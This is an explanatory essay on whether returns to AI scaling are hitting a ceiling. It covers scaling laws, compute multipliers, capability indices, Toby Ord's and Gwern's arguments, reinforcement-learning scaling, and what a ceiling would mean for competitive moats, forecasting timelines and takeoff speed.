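# How a ceiling on scaling returns would change AI competitive moats, timeline forecasts and takeoff speed

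## What scaling is and what it has bought so far

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by using more computing power. Developers of large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done this since the late 2010s, and their models have become far more capable. Methods also improved over this period, so computing power explains only part of the gain. A ceiling on scaling returns would be a point past which extra computing power improves models little or not at all. Whether AI is near such a ceiling matters for three long-running disputes: which companies can keep a lead, when advanced AI will arrive, and whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly.

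People who argue about scaling tend to assume one of two worlds. In a scaling-limited world, known methods keep improving with more computing power, so the pace of progress depends on how fast developers can add it. In an algorithm-limited world, adding computing power to known methods yields little improvement, and the pace depends on new ideas.

### Where the compute goes

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training or running a model. In the largest training runs, it grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, according to figures used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper on whether low-budget models eventually catch up with the best ones. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 3.6 came from higher spending by developers, which is harder to sustain.

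Most of that compute went into pretraining, in which the model predicts each successive token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Nobody teaches the model grammar or arithmetic directly, but learning the rules of arithmetic helps it predict the text of a sum.

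Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Its large-scale use is recent. Sholto Douglas, who works on it at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked", though at that point he saw conclusive proof only in competitive programming and mathematics.

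Developers and users also use compute after training, whenever the model runs, and this is called inference compute. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and every extra token of working takes more operations. Gundlach and colleagues borrow from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) the simple hypothesis that a developer can halve training compute and keep the same performance by doubling inference compute. This can only be a rough rule, and an operation in training generally does not have the same effect on performance as one in inference. The research institute Epoch AI raises this problem first in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A single total for compute can therefore hide a large shift between training and inference.

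### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's errors fall as compute, data and model size grow. Two papers made the idea standard. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found smooth and predictable improvement over a wide range of sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own better-balanced model had the name Chinchilla, and the name stuck to the law. Gundlach and colleagues use it in a form that assumes the best balance and leaves compute as the only variable:

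L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token on average. C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. It is about the loss from guessing among five or six equally likely tokens. The other term, 1070 C^(−0.155), is the reducible loss. The 1070 is a fitted constant, and the exponent 0.155 sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

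Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible part by k^(−0.155). Halving it therefore takes k = 2^(1/0.155), or about 87.5 times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 87.5, or about 7,700 times the starting amount. The table applies the formula to four budgets, using the 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a price based on 2021 hardware.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Reducible part | Predicted loss |
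| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | $100,000 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 10^24 | $10 million | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10^26 | $1 billion | 0.10 | 1.80 |

The first hundredfold increase costs $99,000 and lowers the loss by 0.43, while the last costs $990 million and lowers it by 0.10. The scaling law has always implied diminishing returns, but developers kept scaling because a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do. Whether this flattening curve counts as a ceiling depends on what one measures.

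The compute needed for a halving depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues quote 0.057 as the figure from Kaplan's paper, and with that exponent a halving would take about 190,000 times the compute instead of 90. The two fits are only two years apart. A scaling law describes one training recipe over the range of sizes tested, and it can look quite different when the recipe or the fit changes.

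Both papers are also dated because they describe pretraining, and developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning. Loss on human-written text does not capture the effects of this training, because it measures how well a model imitates a fixed body of text, whereas reinforcement learning and machine-made training data change what the model is learning. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning.

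### Better methods as extra compute

Developers also get better results from the same amount of compute than they used to. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute as its GPT-3 of 2020 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An improvement that gives the result of more compute without using more is a compute multiplier. Examples include the move from Kaplan's balance of data and model size to Hoffmann's, and the use of cleaner training text.

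Epoch AI, which calls the multiplier a "compute efficiency gain", uses it to define effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × accumulated compute multipliers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and has found two improvements since the formula above was fitted, one that multiplies effective compute by 4 and another that multiplies it by 2.5. Together they multiply it by 10, to 10^26 FLOP, so the developer should expect a loss of about 1.80 instead of the 1.84 expected without them. Most estimates put the improvement from better methods at severalfold a year, with very wide error bars.

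Effective compute is a useful simplification, but it is misleading in at least two ways. It treats each improvement as a fixed multiplier on compute, though some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. It also misrepresents distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. On paper that is a multiplier of more than thirty, but it only reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. A developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot distil it into a better one, so the thirtyfold gain does not advance the frontier.

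### Two scales of capability

Loss is an awkward measure of usefulness, and a single benchmark can distinguish between the best models only for a limited time. Weak and very weak models both score near 0%, strong and very strong models both score near 100%, and the best models move quickly through the range in between, where differences in score are informative. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to address this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method and applies it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

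The idea resembles chess ratings, as Epoch AI explains it. Each model gets one number for capability. Each benchmark gets a number for difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A statistical fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and the scale has no maximum. A ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale. The index shares its benchmarks' faults, chiefly that developers can tune a model to the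 tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed models.

The other scale is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals as they complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

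A two-hour time horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable newcomers to the project, not people who already know it, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

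Readings on both scales have risen steeply. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. The gain was 4 points in the first fifteen months and 20 in the next fourteen. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Growth in the time horizon sped up in the same period, but METR's tasks cannot give reliable readings above 16 hours, so the time horizon would be a poor way to detect a slowdown past that point. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for its Claude Mythos Preview.

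It is harder to say how much of this rise came from compute. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which METR studied during an eleven-week investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the resulting November 2026 report, which found that scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration, but this doesn't show how much the steady growth of compute contributed to the overall rise.

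### Moats, timelines and takeoff

A moat is a lasting advantage that competitors cannot cheaply copy. Scale can be a moat if a model that costs ten times as much to train is clearly better and the next tenfold increase will again make a clear difference. The firms with the most capital then lead, and rivals must match their spending to follow. If the next tenfold increase barely improves the model, a lead has to rest on something other than capital. Close scores among the top models do not settle which of these is true, because firms with similarly huge budgets would score alike even if scale alone determined performance. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an ECI of 159 and its Claude Fable 5 had 161, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* took the tight race among leading models as support for the view that models will become commodities. Comparing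 rich developers with poor ones is a better test of whether scale is a moat.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Many forecasts estimate how much effective compute that level requires and how fast the supply grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the level requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, that physical compute grows fivefold a year, and that better methods double its value each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the wait is three years. If physical compute stops growing but methods keep improving at the same rate, the wait is about ten years. If more effective compute of the familiar kind no longer raises ability, the growth rates no longer imply a date. The forecast then depends on when somebody has a new idea, which is much harder to extrapolate.

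Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models imply this could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Returns to scale affect the loop because research also uses compute. If improvements pay off only in ever larger training runs, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the loop will run much more slowly than it could if good ideas worked without more compute. A ceiling could also delay progress for years while companies kept building data centres for other reasons. This would leave a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than a newly found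 method needs, so the first developer to find such a method could scale it up almost at once.

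## Five things a ceiling on scaling can mean

Scaling is hitting limits, according to the latest report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, covered in Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). In the same month, November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing the pretraining loss of its newest models falling steeply. Both can be true, because people use "limit", "ceiling" and "wall" for at least five different claims about scaling, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

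### The five claims

One claim is that pretraining loss is approaching a floor, the irreducible loss in the scaling law. A developer could show this by training larger and larger models, testing them on the same unseen text, and finding that the loss settles at a value that neither more compute nor better methods can lower. The test should include better methods because loss can also level off when one training recipe stops improving with scale.

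Nobody knows where the floor on loss is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes this about his own company's test text in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. These are all far below the 1.7 that the formula in the previous section treats as irreducible, which is possible because the floor depends on the text and OpenAI uses a different one. Reaching the floor would not mean that models had stopped improving. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites research in which models kept improving at other tasks, such as classification, as their loss approached the floor. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will come with larger gains in intelligence.

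A weaker claim is that returns diminish without stopping. Each equal improvement then takes a constant multiple of the compute needed for the one before, such as ten times as much. If so, scores plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale should form a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Microsoft AI (2026) reports this pattern for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, which kept improving at maths and coding through many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

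Scaling can also stop because developers run out of data, power, chips or money. The scaling law still holds, but nobody can scale further. The evidence would be a developer whose models still land on the predicted curve but who cannot get the inputs for the next model.

People have declared data exhausted more often than any other input. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for early essays on scaling, disputes that it has run out in comments under Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. In 2020–2022, when many people believed that developers had already used all the text there was, Common Crawl, the web archive those developers relied on, left out Twitter entirely. Published papers described training on a few million books, while Google Books held a few hundred million. A company with billions of dollars can also license archives, pay people to write, or use its models to generate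 and filter text. On this view, data gets more expensive but doesn't run out. Members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team did see data becoming the scarcer input, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes them as expecting "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there".

Sometimes only the measure has a ceiling, as an exam does at 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that starts at 50% and improves by four equal steps might score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 although the improvement is the same each time. A harder test would show whether the models are still far apart in ability.

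An old projection from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%, but the projection gave only 80% for a billion dollars and 90% for a trillion. Each tenfold increase removes between a fifth and three-tenths of the remaining failures, which is ordinary diminishing returns, even though the success rates look like a wall. Users had already beaten the projected scores by applying existing models more inventively.

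The strongest claim is that some ability lies beyond the current method at any scale. Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI researcher, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued this for years. His March 2026 article *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* cites OpenAI's chief executive in support, because Altman had said he would bet that an architecture as big an advance as the transformer is still to be found. Altman's remark means that a much better method probably exists, which is compatible with the current one still working at a higher price.

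To establish a limit of this sort, researchers would need to find an ability that stays absent over a wide range of compute, even after developers have trained for it directly. Ideally, they would also explain why the method cannot produce it. Flat results alone are weak evidence because abilities have appeared suddenly before. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for over a year, but groundbreaking results began only with a model whose loss was about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In July 2026, Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

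### Ord's scaling paradox

Much of the argument about ceilings is really about diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the pessimistic case in January 2025 in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. He starts from the very scaling laws that developers cite as proof that scaling works. Kaplan's 2020 paper plots loss against compute, and Ord reads an exponent of 0.050 off the graph, a little lower than the 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues quote. He then defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so that halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

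compute ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow that fast. In Ord's view, better methods don't solve this, because they divide the compute required by some factor each year but don't change the exponent. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and in most other fields people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement.

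The paradox is that scaling produced such impressive models despite its poor returns. Ord's explanation is that developers had ample room to spend more, and that the prize could justify enormous costs. He also allows that revenue might grow much faster than technical measures of quality do.

His accuracy measure is the reciprocal of total loss, which includes the irreducible part, so if the floor is 1.7, no amount of scaling can halve a loss of 3. The measure therefore mixes up the loss floor with the rate of progress towards it. The formula from the previous section implies that a 70-fold step removes 48% of the remaining reducible loss. That is still a large step, but the same multiple removes the same share each time.

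Gwern had answered this kind of argument two months before Ord's essay, in Econlib comments from November 2024. The economist Scott Sumner had written that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data, and Gwern replied, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers already knew this in detail because they used the same power laws to design their models. Only a result worse than the known curve would be news, as Gwern also argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

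Ord and Gwern agree about the curve. Ord asks whether the gains are worth the cost, while Gwern asks whether anything has changed, so both can be right. Gwern's question is the better test of a claim that scaling has already hit a ceiling, because a curve that was already steep in 2020 cannot by itself explain a slowdown in 2024. Ord's point is a reason to expect trouble eventually, since a cost that multiplies at every step will exceed any budget.

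### What happened to Orion

Sumner was reacting to news reports about Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted, and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. OpenAI employees told The Information that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter gathered these reports and noted that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals, which gave him an interest in playing down scale. It added that a plateau in pretraining would not mean that deep learning as a whole had stalled.

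Anthropic had not released its expected Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* inferred that neither company had a dramatically better large model, because customers would have paid a high price for one.

Gwern listed what could lie behind such rumours:

- The training run might have failed outright.
- The model might have trained normally and still predicted text less well than expected.
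- The increase in compute might have been too small to expect much.
- Text prediction might be on target while test scores stagnated.
- Test scores might be up while users noticed no difference.

Later events best fit the explanation that compute increased too little. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published on Oxford Martin AIGI's site, puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, whereas each of the two previous generations had increased compute about 70-fold. With Ord's figures, the formula from the previous section predicts a fall in loss of 0.118 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 0.038 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, about a third as much. Anyone who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4's was therefore expecting more than the scaling law predicted, though this is a rough estimate because the formula ignores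 changes in method.

A shortage of chips helps explain why the step was small. A full hundredfold increase would have required a training run of about 10^27 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that this would have taken at least 200,000 GPUs for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

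Reasoning models were also better value. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while GPT-4.5, released two months later, scores 137.6. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first time pretraining compute had fallen in OpenAI's main series.

Larger pretrained models returned in 2026. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI base model codenamed Spud as a new, larger class. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examines the losses that OpenAI published that November. He finds little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a lower loss at GPT-4.5, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute.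 Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If the curve is roughly right, the plateau people saw in 2024 was temporary.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its predicted loss. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises an interview with Jack Whitaker, who says the model performed as the scaling laws predicted. I think this is weak evidence, because outsiders can only estimate the compute behind each OpenAI model and so cannot check his claim.

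### Ord on reinforcement learning

The success of reasoning models moved the argument to reinforcement learning. Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) that it turns compute into ability at a very poor rate, and that developers had nearly used up the gains available for little compute.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, against reinforcement-learning compute, and the other plots them against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each seems to span a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At half the slope, a rise from 20% to 80% needs 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning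 compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, as scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute corresponds to a 100-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, so a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the reinforcement-learning compute. He thinks this is because a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from predicting the next token.

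Developers could accept such a poor rate because they were using almost no compute for reinforcement learning to begin with. The table starts with a model that uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total training compute.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
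| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought other developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from reinforcement learning, after which developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He also believed that pretraining had stalled, so he concluded that more compute would bring less progress than people expected and that timelines should be longer. His argument combines diminishing returns with an approaching limit on inputs.

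Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning but doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers, and the slope depends on the training method. The best example is ScaleRL, a recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025), which had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common alternative, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, which would turn 10,000 into 100. The cost of a fixed level of ability also falls, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year on Epoch AI's estimate. For example, to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and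 GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

Khatri and colleagues also give reinforcement learning a scaling law of its own, an S-curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at the midpoint of the climb, B sets how steep the climb is, and A is the pass rate that unlimited compute would reach. The curve has to flatten because no pass rate can exceed 1. If A equals 1, the model would eventually solve every problem, and the ceiling would come only from the test's maximum score. If A is below 1, the training recipe itself limits the pass rate on those problems.

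The experiments found that A differs between methods, while many popular adjustments mostly change B. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, early results predicted the rest well. But *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably identify A until a run is long enough for its curve to flatten.

A limit on one recipe may also be temporary. The same paper found that models with lower pretraining loss do better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so better pretraining can keep reinforcement learning productive. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data, grader quality and architecture among the factors that can raise A. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared many models and found that some tasks quickly reach a stable ceiling set by model size, while the ceiling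 in mathematics has kept rising.

Progress in 2026 does not support Ord's longer timelines. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 150.3 when he wrote, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 the following June. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

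None of this is much evidence about the slope Ord measured. Pretraining, which he had thought stalled, improved again, and developers needed nowhere near a million times the compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. He may well be right that brute-force reinforcement learning is unaffordable. But poor returns on compute did not lead to slow progress, because better methods and training tasks made up the difference.

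### Which ceilings leave room for progress

In the usual formula, returns diminish all the way down to a loss floor, so these two limits go together. Diminishing returns also make a shortage of inputs more likely. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it did between 2010 and 2022, a 70-fold increase takes about 2.6 years. If spending stopped growing and only better chips added compute, at 1.4 times a year, it would take almost 13 years. Scores on a test can reach the maximum while nothing else is limited, and an ability can stay out of reach of the current method while loss keeps falling and money is plentiful.

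A saturated test leaves the most room for further progress, since researchers only need a harder test. Under diminishing returns, known methods keep working for anyone who can pay. A shortage of inputs lasts until someone builds more data centres, finds more data or gets more out of what is available. At a loss floor, models stop getting better at predicting text, but other training can still raise ability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Only a limit on the method makes extra compute useless for the ability in question, and even then other abilities may keep improving while researchers look for a new method.

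## Scaling-limited and algorithm-limited worlds

If the world's AI compute stopped growing tomorrow, developers could still use their existing chips and look for better methods, but nobody could train a much larger model than today's. Most progress would stop in a scaling-limited world, where it came from growth in compute, but would barely slow in an algorithm-limited world, where extra compute was already contributing little.

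Most answers fall somewhere in between. If compute grows by a factor g each year and better methods multiply its value by m, effective compute grows by g × m. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the share of progress that survives a freeze is:

share remaining = ln m / (ln m + ln g)

If compute grows fivefold and methods add a threefold gain, methods account for ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of the growth in effective compute. An advance that used to take two years would take about five if only methods kept improving. The formula assumes that effective compute still raises ability, which is false at a ceiling. It also assumes that methods would improve just as fast without more compute, which is false if some methods help only in ever larger training runs or if researchers need more compute to find them.

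### Multipliers and changes to the curve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2025 example that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to explain compute multipliers. A developer who finds a twofold multiplier can get 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The multiplier halves the cost of each level of performance but leaves the shape of the curve relating performance to spending unchanged. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

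In the scaling law, a multiplier m simply takes its place next to the compute:

L = 1070 (m × C)^(−0.155) + 1.7

A model with 10^26 FLOP of training compute has a reducible loss of about 0.10. A tenfold multiplier lowers that to 0.07, and a thousandfold multiplier lowers it to 0.03. No multiplier, however large, can bring total loss below 1.7. If the curve flattened earlier, say at 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold multiplier would let a developer reach the plateau with a tenth of the compute, but it would not improve the best model. A true ceiling therefore stops multipliers from improving frontier models for the same reason that it stops extra chips from doing so.

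Researchers can get past a ceiling only by changing the scaling curve itself, for example by raising its exponent. Suppose a new method has an exponent of 0.186 instead of 0.155, and the old and new methods do equally well at 10^20 FLOP. The new method is then equivalent to a compute multiplier of 2.5 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who compared the methods at only one size would see an ordinary multiplier. To detect the higher exponent, researchers have to train with both methods at several sizes and see whether the gap widens.

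The irreducible loss can also change, because text becomes more predictable when a model has seen more of what precedes it. A model that has read a whole detective novel can predict the murderer's name on the last page much better than a model that has read only that page, which is close to guessing. Methods that let models use longer texts could therefore lower the irreducible loss. Reinforcement learning is a more radical change, because it replaces text prediction with a different goal.

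### How much of the progress came from methods

For several years, the standard estimate was that better methods were worth about a threefold increase in compute each year. It came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) added time to a scaling law, so that the same compute counts for more in a later model. They then found the yearly rate that best explained how well past models had predicted text. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range was 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 down to 1.5 a year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more than better methods.

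*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, gives a higher figure. Epoch AI reports that developers needed about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The researchers combined the capability scores of frontier models with estimates of training compute, then separated the gains associated with more compute from those associated with a later date. As a hypothetical example, if ten times the compute added 0.4 units on their scale and a year of better methods added 0.3, the year would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.3/0.4), or about 5.6.

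The two figures measure different things, which may explain part of the gap. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on better training data, and Byrnes expects this to raise benchmark scores more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text.

Neither figure is precise. Epoch AI's literature review found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and one method that draws lines through a handful of models has produced 30,000. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model took. Some estimates also assume that every company had equally good methods on any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have led one paper to overestimate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

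A tenfold yearly gain in compute efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little model designs changed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the efficiency of old and new model designs trained with varying amounts of compute. The designs include the LSTM, which was common in language models until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold.

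Almost all of that gain comes from two changes, the Transformer and Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data, and both matter more in larger training runs. By Byrnes's reading, five smaller improvements that the researchers tested gave a combined gain of less than 1.5 times. Another improvement, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, gave a gain of about 2 times.

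The two measured points imply that the Transformer's advantage grows with roughly the 0.4 power of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the advantage almost doubles every year without any new invention. Byrnes describes this as "milking ever more advantage" from a single switch. Yearly estimates that count this gain as a steady stream of new methods will overstate progress during a freeze, because the gain would stop when compute stopped growing.

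However, the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10^17, so the figure for 10^23 extrapolates a trend that nobody has tested over the last five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale do.

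Byrnes sorts the improvements into five groups. He says he wrote his analysis quickly and has never trained a language model, but the groups are useful because they behave so differently.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better training rules | Probably less than 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings |
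| Longer context | Ways to save memory on long texts | Very important, but no figure |
| Tuning to particular hardware | Faster code, numbers stored with fewer bits | Perhaps 20 times over a careless first version, then a limit |
| Better data | Expert-written examples, text from stronger models, filtering | Large, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, tools, images | Not a matter of efficiency |

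Tuning is the clearest example of a gain that runs out, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. Byrnes also suspects that people count this gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then tunes the system back to 60%. The engineers may report a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but the company has only recovered the efficiency it lost by expanding. He thinks such double counting may explain Amodei's estimate of about fourfold improvement a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

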